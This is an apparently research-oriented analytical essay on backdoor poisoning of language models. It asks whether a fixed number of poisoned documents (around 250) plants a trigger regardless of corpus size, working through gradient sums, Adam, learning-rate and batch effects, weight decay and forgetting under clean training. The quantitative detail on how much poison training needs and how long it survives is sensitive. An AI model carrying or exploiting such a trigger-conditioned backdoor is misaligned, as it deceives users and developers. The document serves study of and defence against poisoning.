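Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, so anyone could count how often the trigger of three Latin-looking words occurs in the half-trained model's clean data. Souly and colleagues report no such count for any of their triggers in the main text of their study. A count would answer only part of the question, because it finds exact matches, and a network may treat a similar string, with different capitals or brackets, as partly the same context. Outsiders also cannot make this count for commercial models, whose training data is private.

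The number of passes is easier to establish, because developers record it. The Llama fine-tuning runs, for example, used a single pass. If a model goes through its corpus R times, the trigger's row gets kR updates, so poison count alone is not enough to compare runs with different numbers of passes. The premise matters most when the training budget is fixed. A developer who doubles the corpus but keeps the same number of steps trains on each poisoned document half as often. With t fixed, n does not cancel in the formula (1 − ηk/n)^t, so the backdoor's progress depends on the poisoned share, k/n. Changing the batch size or learning rate has a similar effect, because it alters how much each poisoned document moves the row. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even those the current batch does not touch. In the table, that would shrink the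 trigger's row during long stretches of clean text.

Counts can't establish that contexts share no parameters, and in neural networks they do share them, because every document updates the same weights. In fine-tuning experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues found that the harmless examples kept their backdoor conditional on its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the behaviour was no longer hidden. In a table with a separate row for each context, the rows without the trigger would have stayed the same even with no harmless examples.

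A weaker condition may be enough for a backdoor to exist. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined the memorization capacity of a family of classifiers. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis that contains the same result, explains it as the number of additional sets of inputs, irrelevant to the clean data, that a classifier can memorize in addition to the correct answers. If this capacity is zero, the kind of backdoor attack Manoj and Blum study cannot succeed. If it is above zero for inputs that carry a possible trigger, a successful attack exists. A table with an unused row has such capacity, and a network whose weights all serve many purposes may have it too. But the theorem concerns whether some classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned data, not whether training finds that classifier or whether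 later updates from clean text move the model away from it.

Even slight sharing could matter because there are so many clean documents. If clean documents were as long as the average poisoned one, the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus would contain about 155 million of them, or some 600,000 for every poisoned document. If each clean document weakened the backdoor by one 600,000th as much as a poisoned document strengthens it, and these effects added up, the clean and poisoned documents' effects would cancel out.

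## How updates from poisoned documents add up over training

Even when no clean document contradicts a trigger, the model can learn it only from the few updates that include poisoned documents. For 250 poisoned documents to have the same effect in a corpus of 260 billion tokens as in one of 12 billion, those updates must add up to about the same total in both training runs. Whether they do depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the optimizer.

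### The weight change as a sum

Under plain gradient descent, adding up the updates of all the steps gives the total change in the weights over a run, where η_t is the learning rate at step t and B is the number of sequences in a batch:

w_end − w_start = − sum over steps t of (η_t / B) × (sum of g_i over the sequences i in batch t)

Here g_i is the gradient of sequence i, computed with the weights as they stand at that step. The sum splits into terms from clean sequences and terms from poisoned ones. Suppose there are k poisoned documents, each filling one sequence. If the learning rate and batch size stay constant, and ḡ is the average gradient of a poisoned document, the poisoned part is

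− k × (η/B) × ḡ

This expression contains the poison count k but not the corpus size. A larger corpus adds clean terms to the other part of the sum and spreads the poisoned terms further apart.

This first-order estimate assumes each step is small enough that its effect on the model's behaviour is proportional to its size. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses the same kind of sum to work out how much each training example contributes to a model's performance on a test example. Each time the training example appears in a batch, its contribution grows by the dot product of its gradient with the test example's gradient, which is large when both gradients push the weights in the same direction. For a single update, this estimate of the change in loss is generally off by less than 10%.

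The estimate also assumes that ḡ is the same in short and long runs. But if the 250 poisoned documents are evenly spaced, the model has trained on about 6 billion tokens when it reaches the 125th in the smaller corpus and about 130 billion in the larger, so that document's gradient may differ between the two. Equal sums of poisoned updates also produce equal backdoors only if updates from clean documents don't change the triggered behaviour.

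### The same 250 documents in a short and a long run

The Pythia models serve as an illustration here. Their batch size was 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. Souly and colleagues do not report the batch size, learning rate or optimiser of the models they trained from scratch, so these figures do not describe those runs.

A corpus of 12 billion tokens takes about 5,700 steps, and 250 poisoned documents arrive about once every 23 steps. A corpus of 260 billion tokens takes about 124,000 steps, and the same 250 documents arrive about once every 496. In both runs, each poisoned document makes up 1/1,024 of its batch. About 250 batches contain one, or slightly fewer in the short run, where two documents sometimes land in the same batch. The poisoned documents therefore contribute the same total to the sum of updates in both runs.

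The combined update from 250 poisoned documents is also very small, to first order equal to that from a quarter of one fully poisoned batch. When Souly's team trained Pythia checkpoints on fully poisoned batches, the language-switching backdoor needed about four of them, or some 4,000 poisoned sequences. Switching to German is harder than producing gibberish, so the 250 and 4,000 figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that scattered documents may have more effect than the first-order estimate implies.

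### Batch size and learning rate at larger scale

Developers usually change these settings as they scale up. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which fits formulas to many models trained from scratch, finds that the best batch size depends mainly on the size of the dataset, and the best learning rate on both the dataset and the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) treats the number of steps and the batch size as separate quantities when predicting a model's loss. This distinction matters for poisoning because a document's weight in the sum is η/B. Training on a larger corpus by taking more steps does not change that weight, while using bigger batches reduces it unless the learning rate rises too.

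The table shows how much this could matter, assuming plain gradient descent and that 250 documents are just enough in the 12-billion-token run. It leaves out any difference between small and large models.

| How the run grows from 12 to 260 billion tokens | Steps | Weight of each poisoned document, relative to the short run | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batch size, same learning rate | 124,000 | 1 | 250 |
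| Same batch size, learning rate divided by 2.2 | 124,000 | 0.46 | 540 |
| Batch 22 times larger, same learning rate | 5,700 | 0.05 | 5,400 |
| Batch 22 times larger, learning rate 4.7 times higher | 5,700 | 0.21 | 1,200 |
| Batch and learning rate both 22 times larger | 5,700 | 1 | 250 |

In the third row, the number of poisoned documents needed grows in proportion to the corpus, so the attacker again needs a fixed share of the data, even though no clean document contains the trigger.

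The second row comes from *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), which finds that at a fixed batch size the best learning rate falls roughly with the fourth root of the amount of data. It falls faster with model size, roughly with the square root, but one update may also change a larger model's output more, so the effect of model size is hard to convert into a number of documents. When developers also choose the best batch size, the best learning rate instead rises with the amount of data, which would offset some of the effect of bigger batches.

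The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, so the third row cannot describe the from-scratch runs unless larger models learn far more from each document. The second row is harder to rule out because, under the fourth-root rule, the 600-million-parameter model would need only about 40% more poisoned documents for a corpus four times larger. The published learning curves are too scattered to show a difference of that size.

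### What changing the learning rate did

If only the sum of the updates mattered, a learning rate 16 times higher would cut the required number of documents by a factor of 16. Souly's team came close to testing this with GPT-3.5-turbo and the language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 1, so each poisoned example had its own update, and tried 0 to 180 poisoned examples in steps of ten. OpenAI's service lets users set a multiplier on its learning rate. The attack success rate passed 80% with 90 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 1, and with 20 at a multiplier of 16.

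Because the counts rose in tens, the true thresholds could lie between 80 and 90 at the lower learning rate and between 10 and 20 at the higher one, so the required number fell by a factor of about four to nine. The learning rate clearly matters, as the sum predicts, but each update at the higher rate had the effect of only about four to nine updates at the lower rate, not 16. Lower learning rates also raised the required number when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples.

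Most training runs vary the learning rate, typically lowering it towards the end, so a document's weight in the sum of updates depends on when the model trains on it. If poisoned documents are scattered at random, their average weight is the schedule's average learning rate. That average does not change when developers stretch the same schedule over a longer run, so the schedule alone does not make the sum depend on the poisoned share of the data.

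The learning rate schedule matters a great deal when the poisoned examples are bunched together. With a constant learning rate, Llama learned the backdoor from 100 or more poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning. When the rate instead fell steadily from the same starting value, examples at the end had little effect, although shuffled examples worked about as well as before. This is unsurprising, because examples at the end get a much lower rate. If the rate falls to zero over 10,000 examples, and the last 200 are the 100 poisoned examples and their matching refusals, those 200 have an average learning rate of 1% of the starting value, compared with 50% for examples scattered through the run.

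When the test was repeated on three Pythia checkpoints, this time with the learning rate each had in the original training run, the backdoor again formed after roughly the same number of poisoned batches. The results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, which had a higher learning rate.

### Clipping and the Adam optimiser

Large training runs rarely use plain gradient descent, and many use gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole batch gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, groups this kind of clipping with plain gradient descent because each update is still a weighted sum of gradients. Clipping shrinks the clean and poisoned parts of a batch by the same factor. As long as clipping is about as frequent in long runs as in short ones, it changes every document's weight equally, and the total effect of the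 poisoned documents still depends on how many there are.

Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, is a bigger departure. For each weight it keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares:

m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

and it moves the weight by η × m_t / √v_t. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. The constant β₂ sets how long v remembers, about 1/(1 − β₂) steps. That is 1,000 steps for β₂ = 0.999 and 20 for β₂ = 0.95, both of which developers use.

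The effect of dividing by √v on a poisoned document's update depends on what else uses the weight. If clean text constantly produces gradients on the weight, those gradients determine √v, which stays about the same from one poisoned document to the next. Each poisoned document then adds about the same amount, as in the simple sum, and the count rule still holds.

A weight that only poisoned documents use behaves differently. Its gradient is zero until a document arrives, and then v jumps and slowly decays. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) describes the consequence: a single rare, large gradient stays in the denominator for many later steps, and the next one may arrive before it has decayed. Closely spaced documents therefore hold back one another's updates. For equal, evenly spaced gradients, with β₁ = 0.9, the formulas above give these movements per document, in multiples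 of the learning rate:

| | One document every 23 steps | One document every 496 steps |
|---|---|---|
| β₂ = 0.999 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| β₂ = 0.95 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

With the longer memory, 250 documents move such a weight about four times as far in the large corpus as in the small one. Corpus size matters again, but now a larger corpus helps the attacker. Batch size has no effect, because shrinking a document's gradient shrinks m and √v by the same factor. Real weights probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

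Earlier work on rare words supports this. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and grouped the tokens it had to predict by frequency. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. They also analysed a simplified case in which each class of examples has its own input, much as the trigger has its own row in a table. After t steps on a class with frequency π, the loss under gradient descent is proportional to 1/(πt). Since πt is proportional to the number of examples seen from that class, the loss depends on that count. Under sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by a fixed amount, the loss falls exponentially with t whatever the frequency.

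The second result does not apply directly to a trigger. In the simplified case, every step includes some examples of the rare class, but most pretraining batches contain no trigger and so produce no gradient from it for Adam to scale up. In addition, Kunstner and colleagues studied rare tokens as prediction targets, whereas a trigger is a rare input. They suggest that rare inputs may also slow gradient descent, but they did not test this.

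Kar's analysis shows how Adam can make a model give a rare token less probability than its frequency in the data warrants. In the output layer, every step on which the token does not appear pushes its score down slightly, and each appearance pushes it up a lot. Adam divides the upward push by a √v that has just jumped, and the later downward pushes by a √v that is shrinking. The size of the error depends on κ, the average gap between appearances multiplied by 1 − β₂. In the formula for evenly spaced appearances, the token keeps 77% of its proper probability at κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 10. In Kar's experiments, on a small model trained on synthetic text, rare tokens also received too little probability, on average about 7% of the proper amount with β₂ = 0.95 and about 94% with β₂ = 0.999.

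With one appearance every 496 steps, κ is about 0.5 for β₂ = 0.999 and 25 for β₂ = 0.95. But the error arises only when something pushes in the opposite direction between appearances. If clean text pulls even slightly against the triggered behaviour, Adam could make that pull count for much more during long gaps than the simple sum implies.

The choice of optimiser can also change which documents matter. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated the value of each training example by retraining on many subsets of the data, once with gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Contributions still add up under Adam if its running averages are treated as fixed at each step, and a formula built on that assumption closely matched the measured changes. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End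 Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, learns rare classes more evenly than Adam. A poison count measured with one optimiser may therefore not hold for another.

### Many poisoned documents in one batch

In the simple sum, ten poisoned documents count the same whether they share a batch or arrive in ten separate ones. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming Pythia's training for 100 steps. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in each affected batch (roughly 100, 250 or 500 sequences) and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

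When the density of poisoned sequences within each poisoned batch was fixed, the backdoor needed the same number of poisoned sequences however often those batches came, which is consistent with their updates adding up. At higher densities, the model had to see more poisoned sequences before the attack worked, while the number of steps it needed fell only slightly.

They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, and that packing the same documents into fewer batches provides too few. They leave this for further investigation and note that the effect appeared only with many poisoned sequences per batch, which they do not expect in realistic attacks.

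A two-weight example shows why successive steps might strengthen a backdoor more than one large step. Suppose the backdoor's strength is a × b, where a measures how well the network recognises the trigger and b how strongly recognition changes the output. The gradient for a is proportional to b and vice versa, so increasing either weight speeds up the growth of the other. Suppose also that both weights start at the same small value, and that each poisoned document, in its own step, raises each weight by 10% of the other. Ten documents in ten steps multiply a × b by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Ten documents in one step all use the starting values, so they double each weight and multiply the product by only 4. Reaching 6.7 in one step would take about 16 documents. A higher learning rate also gives less than proportional gains in this example, since a rate 16 times higher cuts the number of steps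 needed by a factor of 10.

Adam and gradient clipping are another possible explanation. Both limit how far one step can move the weights, so a batch with five times as much poison may move them much less than five times as far. The published experiments do not separate these possibilities. A further experiment could pack the same documents into fewer batches under plain gradient descent without clipping. If packing still made the documents less effective, the limits on step size could not be the cause.

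The number of poisoned documents is a good measure of an attack only when poison is sparse. In the illustrative runs above, 250 randomly placed documents fall in about 245 different batches in the small corpus and almost exactly 250 in the large one. The number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned updates are nearly equal there, so the from-scratch experiments cannot show which of the two determines the effect on the model. The distinction would matter with very large batches, where several poisoned documents could share a training step.

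### Equal counts with unequal results

Using the average gradient ḡ also hides differences between documents. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B in three backdoor settings, keeping the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples were poisoned. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. The number of poisoned examples can therefore predict the result of a typical random selection, as in the 2025 study, but not of every selection.

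The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between setups. In Pallakonda and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, backdoors became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples, while GPT-3.5-turbo needed fewer than 100 to learn a language-switching backdoor. Changing the learning rate alone shifted GPT-3.5-turbo's requirement by a factor of at least four, so some of the variation between studies may come from training settings rather than the models or behaviours.

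The clearest evidence against equal sums comes from research on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining data, each up to 256 times, after removing documents that matched them. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same insertions in both. On nearly all their tests, the model trained on the larger corpus memorised the inserted text less well for the same number of copies. The models were the same size, so the result cannot be due to larger models learning differently from smaller ones. Wei and colleagues recommend enlarging the corpus to dilute sensitive data, which is close to the opposite of what the gibberish experiments suggest for backdoors.

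Part of the difference may come from the clean text. Even after every copy of a biography is removed, ordinary web pages still have many sentences that say where someone was born, each followed by a different place, and these train the model on nearly the same prediction. Far fewer sentences resemble a rare trigger followed by random tokens. Forgetting between copies may explain another part of the difference. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that each exposure to a fact raises its probability and that later training erodes the gain.

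## How clean training still reaches a backdoor through shared weights

A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so training on a clean page about tax law also changes, by some amount, what the model does after the trigger. This would not happen if the model were a table with a separate row of scores for each context. The rare-trigger argument holds only if the interference from each clean document is very small, because clean documents vastly outnumber poisoned ones.

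### What one clean step does to a backdoor

Let L_p be the model's loss on a poisoned document, so that a low L_p means a strong backdoor. Let g_p be the gradient of that loss and g_c the gradient of a clean batch. A clean training step moves the weights by −η g_c, where η is the learning rate, and to first order the loss on the poisoned document changes by

change in L_p ≈ −η (g_c · g_p)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises L_p and weakens the backdoor, and the clean gradient is called a contrary gradient. If it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor. In the table it was exactly zero because the clean documents and the trigger shared no cells.

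Most weights in a language model sit in layers that multiply a list of incoming activities by a matrix. If we compare one token position in a clean document with one in a poisoned document, such a layer contributes

(a_c · a_p) × (e_c · e_p)

to the dot product. Here a is the activity that enters the layer, and e is the error signal, which records how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. The contribution is close to zero if either factor is. If the network has come to represent the trigger with its own pattern of activity, a page about tax law will not produce that pattern, and the first factor nearly vanishes.

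Image classifiers provide some evidence for such separate patterns. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), "student" classifiers learned to imitate backdoored "teachers" using only clean images. The teachers responded to artificial triggers almost every time, but the students almost never did. The internal channels that carried these backdoors contributed little when the teachers processed clean images. The experiments tested what clean data passes on to a new network, so they are indirect evidence about whether clean training erases a backdoor from an existing language model.

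We should also expect some overlap, because triggers are made of ordinary pieces such as brackets and capital letters. These are common in web pages and computer code, and every clean document that contains them updates the representations the model uses to recognise the trigger. The second factor does little to protect a gibberish backdoor from clean training. Poisoned documents train the model to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary, while almost every position in clean text trains it to favour a few plausible tokens. The error signals therefore tend to oppose each other, and only the difference in activity keeps the product small.

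Whether these small products have a consistent sign matters more than how large each one is. Suppose a clean document typically changes the backdoor's strength by a thousandth as much as a poisoned document does, and weakens it as often as it strengthens it. Over the roughly 155 million documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, independent changes would mostly cancel, leaving a net change of about 0.001 × √155,000,000, or 12 poisoned documents' worth. The 250 poisoned documents would easily outweigh that. If every clean document weakened the backdoor, the changes would add up to 155,000 poisoned documents' worth.

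Clean data can also help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write number sequences for a user called Michael. The same model, without that instruction, wrote clean sequences for other users. A student model fine-tuned on a few thousand of Michael's sequences alone still answered in English. A student fine-tuned on those sequences mixed with the clean ones answered in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, and in English for other names.

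### Why clean training removes a fraction of the backdoor

The first-order formula describes a single step. Over many steps, the effect of clean training also depends on how far the poisoned documents have moved the weights. After billions of tokens, the average clean gradient is small. If a poisoned document then moves the weights in a direction that slightly raises the clean loss, clean batches push them back, and the push grows with the displacement. Let h be the curvature of the clean loss in that direction, meaning how quickly its slope increases. Under plain gradient descent, each clean step then removes a fraction ηh of the displacement. If the clean loss does not depend on that direction, h is zero and the displacement stays.

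Weight decay removes a further fraction ηλ, where λ is the decay setting. The total fraction removed per step is therefore

r = η(h + λ)

Weight decay shrinks a backdoor's weights by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, even if clean text produces no gradient on those weights. AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser, applies decay in the same way, although its gradient term is more complicated.

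Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, calculate how much weight decay shrinks early updates over a whole training run. The final weights are a sum of all the updates, each multiplied by (1 − ηλ) once for every later step. Assuming a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama 3 405B, they estimate that the direct contribution of the first 10% of training has shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For OLMo-7B, an open model, the same is true of the first 40%. Early data can still matter indirectly, because it influenced the rest of training.

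### A model of gain and loss

A simple model shows how slow this loss has to be if the number of poisoned documents is to decide the result. Suppose each poisoned document adds one unit of strength to the backdoor, each training step removes a fraction r of whatever strength there is, and the poisoned documents arrive s steps apart. After n documents, the strength is

(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − r)^s

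As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − q), where the loss between two documents equals the gain from one.

With the same Pythia-sized batches and r at 0.001, the ceiling is 44 units when poisoned documents are 23 steps apart (250 documents in 12 billion tokens) and 2.6 units when they are 496 steps apart (250 in 260 billion). A backdoor that needs 10 units would form after 12 documents in the smaller corpus but never in the larger one, however long training continued at that spacing.

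| Fraction removed per step | Steps to lose half the strength | Strength after 250 documents in 12 billion tokens | Strength after 250 documents in 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 690 | 44 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 | 190 | 21 |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 | 243 | 144 |
| 0.000001 | 690,000 | 249 | 235 |

For k documents spread evenly over a run of T steps, the final strength is approximately

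k × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

When rT is much smaller than 1, this is close to k, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. When rT is much larger than 1, it is close to k/(rT). At a fixed batch size, T is proportional to the size of the corpus, so the strength then depends on the share of documents that are poisoned. Forgetting can therefore make the share matter even if no clean document contains the trigger. The strength stays within 10% of k only if the backdoor would take more than three times the length of the whole run to lose half its strength.

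The 2025 learning curves only loosely limit how fast backdoors can have faded. In the 600-million-parameter runs, the backdoor emerged after between 150 and 250 poisoned documents. If the least diluted run needed 150 and the most diluted needed 250, then under the decay model r could be about 0.0001 per step, which would halve the backdoor's strength every 7,000 steps. Training for that many steps uses roughly 1.2 times the Chinchilla-optimal corpus for a language model of this size. These runs could not have ruled out forgetting at that speed, which would be far from negligible.

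### Planted backdoors under further clean training

Souly and colleagues also measured forgetting directly. They trained the language-switching backdoor into Pythia until its ASR was close to 1, then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, in a way that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

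In a related test, the model trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule, then completed the schedule with about 1,000 clean steps. The ASR declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, whereas in the decay model above, the ASR falls by a constant fraction at every step. With logarithmic decay, most of the drop comes early, and each further tenfold increase in clean training lowers the ASR by about the same amount.

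Logarithmic decay is much more compatible with the count rule. Suppose, for example, that a document's contribution loses a tenth of its original size each time the number of later steps grows tenfold. Averaged over documents scattered through the run, the loss would be about 33% in the 12-billion-token run and 47% in the 260-billion-token run. The longer run would then need about 25% more poisoned documents, which is about the largest increase consistent with the learning curves for the smallest and largest models.

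The test has two limitations. When ASR is near 1, it is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength, because the backdoor can weaken considerably before it starts to fail. The tested range easily covers the 496-step gaps between documents in the long training run, but not the run's full 124,000 steps.

In the same experiment, clean text corrected some effects of the poison much faster than others. Training on fully poisoned batches made the model switch to German after some strings that only resembled the trigger, so its near-trigger accuracy fell, although its behaviour on ordinary text did not change. During the clean training that followed, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 1, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The dot product would lead one to expect this difference, because clean text has many unusual words followed by more English, and the model probably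 represents them more like the near-triggers than like the trigger. The response to near-triggers may also have been weaker to begin with, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. In either case, clean updates changed weights that the poison had also changed.

Clean training before the poison did not make later Pythia checkpoints more resistant than earlier ones. But the poison came last in each case, so that test cannot show whether clean text erases poison the model has already learned.

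Fine-tuning gave a different result. Souly's team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on the poisoned examples and their matching refusals, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. None of those instructions contained the trigger or a harmful request, so interference must have caused most of the decline.

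Yet dataset size made little difference when the team shuffled the poisoned examples through the data. The gain-and-loss model cannot easily account for both results. If 100,000 harmless examples remove 95% of a backdoor's strength, rT is about 3, and a shuffled attack in a dataset of that size should need roughly three times as many poisoned examples as one in a very small dataset. The model may be leaving out an effect of spacing. Bordt and colleagues found that language models retained repeated benchmark questions best when the copies were spread as evenly as possible through training, and less well when they were clustered near the beginning or the end. If later poisoned examples add strength and also make earlier gains last longer, a shuffled backdoor would fade more slowly than one planted all at once.

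The order of the data also affected how easily Llama learned the backdoor. Twenty poisoned examples left a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end, after the harmless instructions. With 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000, an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the harmless fine-tuning shifts the weights to where the backdoor is harder to learn.

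This seems to conflict with the Pythia checkpoints, where earlier clean training made no difference. That is possibly because the Pythia checkpoints were continuing the same training on the same kind of text, while the first few thousand fine-tuning examples move a chat model towards new behaviour. The optimiser may also explain some of the difference. The Pythia runs reloaded its saved state, but if the fine-tuning runs started Adam afresh, its running averages would have been empty and the first few steps unusually large.

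Clean examples can also train against the backdoor's behaviour without containing its trigger. To imitate safety training, the team fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. The backdoor depends on the model answering in German, and these examples train it not to. In terms of the dot product, the error signals were directly opposed, and the activity overlapped enough for the clean examples to weaken the backdoor.

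The team cautions that GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor may have been easy to remove because commercial fine-tuning probably changes relatively few weights. But the result weakens any claim that clean data leaves a backdoor intact simply because the data lacks its trigger. Clean data may be less likely to correct a gibberish backdoor, since an attacker's random tokens have little in common with the text in clean documents.

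### Harmless text that nothing contradicts

In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models memorised passages less well when trained on the larger corpus, even though the team had removed matching documents. If the absence of contradicting text were enough to prevent dilution, it should have protected these passages too, not just backdoors.

Weight decay could explain part of this. The run on 100 billion tokens took 48,000 steps and the run on 500 billion took 238,500. Both used the same batch size, a decay setting of 0.1, and a learning rate that fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004, so weight decay shrank each weight by an average of about 0.0022% per step. By this estimate, an update from the very start kept about 35% of its size to the end of the shorter run and 0.5% to the end of the longer one. If copies were spread evenly through training, 62% of their combined updates would survive the shorter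 run and 19% the longer one, about a threefold difference. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot benchmark questions faster than weight decay alone would predict, at all four decay settings they tried, and that models also forget without any weight decay.

Wei's team also varied when the inserted text appeared, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. So the models learned the early text, and later clean training erased it.

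But the dilution is weaker at high counts. In the 500-billion-token model, when a simple loss-based test compared a book passage inserted 64 times with one never inserted, it almost always identified the inserted one. At 256 copies it made no errors. The 2025 study used 250 poisoned documents, which is close to that highest count. Wei's results therefore show that forgetting changes the number of copies needed, but they don't suggest that a few hundred copies leave no trace in a corpus of this size.

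Bordt and colleagues tested a wider range of corpus sizes for a fixed model. They inserted benchmark questions at random into the training data of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters and measured how much better the models did on those questions than on ones they had never seen. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on twice its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. At 15 times the optimal amount, the advantage was too small to distinguish from statistical noise.

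When model and corpus grew together, following the Chinchilla rule, the dilution was no longer visible. Four copies of the inserted text raised accuracy by about 6 points in the smallest model and about 16 in each of the two largest. This resembles the 2025 result for backdoors, but it cannot mean that clean data leaves the inserted text intact, because the same study shows clean data eroding it in a model of fixed size.

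Part of the reason is that larger models forget more slowly. Bordt's team resumed training of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models after inserting four copies of several benchmarks. In the larger model, 25,000 further steps removed 87% of the gain from those copies. The forgetting curves matched when the team stretched the smaller model's curve by the ratio of parameter counts, 5.9. If the forgetting rate r is inversely proportional to model size and the Chinchilla-optimal number of steps T is proportional to it, then rT is the same for every model. The same number of poisoned documents would then work at every size, even if clean training removed a large part of each document's effect.

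This gives a rival explanation for the main 2025 finding, so comparisons at a fixed model size are more informative. For backdoored models trained from scratch, those comparisons cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes. A backdoor might also last longer than a benchmark question. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random or unique strings differently from the questions they tested. And every poisoned document in the gibberish experiments teaches the same simple response, while reciting a passage requires a model to retain much more.

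A controlled experiment on stored facts shows which kinds of clean text interfere most. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each parameter stored. They then made these useful biographies one eighth of the training text and filled the rest with "junk". The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, but the amount of useful knowledge they stored fell by a factor of up to 20.

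This result is consistent with the rare-trigger account. A fixed number of exposures had a much weaker effect once there was more junk, because the junk closely resembled the useful text. It consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, written in the same way. The names came from the same pool, so each part of a useful person's name also appeared in thousands of junk biographies, each time with different facts, and only the full combination identified the person. The junk therefore produced activity very similar to that of the useful text but trained the model towards different answers. By the reasoning above, both factors in the dot product were large.

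Two variations support this reading. When the junk consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm. A model soon learns such text, and the loss and gradient on it become small, so it has little effect on anything else. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the drop in capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures and the token, the models stored as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk.

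That special token was much like a trigger. It marked an eighth of the training text, so it was not rare, but the junk never contained it, and the model could learn to treat whatever followed it separately. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that a marker found in only one kind of document protects what the model learns from those documents. But the protection was incomplete at 100 exposures, where half the capacity was still missing.

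The memorisation results and the junk experiment therefore limit the rare-trigger account but do not refute it. They rule out its simplest version, in which a backdoor's success depends only on the number of poisoned examples whenever clean text never contains the relevant string. The inserted passages never appeared in clean text, yet clean data still diluted them. For success to depend only on the number of poisoned examples, interference from clean data must also be weak enough that little of the backdoor fades before training ends.

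Models trained far beyond the Chinchilla-optimal amount would be a much stricter test, and such models are common. Bordt and colleagues put OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the optimal amount. Suppose a backdoor lost half its strength each time the model trained on another 1.2 times the optimal amount of clean text, the fastest rate consistent with the 600-million-parameter runs. In the gain-and-loss model, an attacker would then need nearly eight times as many documents at 17.5 times the optimal amount as at the optimal amount. If clean text did not interfere, the attacker would need the same number at both. The backdoor experiments that trained models from scratch did not vary the amount of clean text that widely at a fixed model size. The fine-tuning experiments varied it a hundredfold, with little effect, but they started from finished chat models.

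## What happens when clean data contains the trigger or something like it

Clean text may barely dilute a backdoor because it contains no examples of what normally follows the trigger. If so, clean text with such examples should dilute it more. Researchers can test this without building ever larger corpora by choosing triggers that already appear in clean text.

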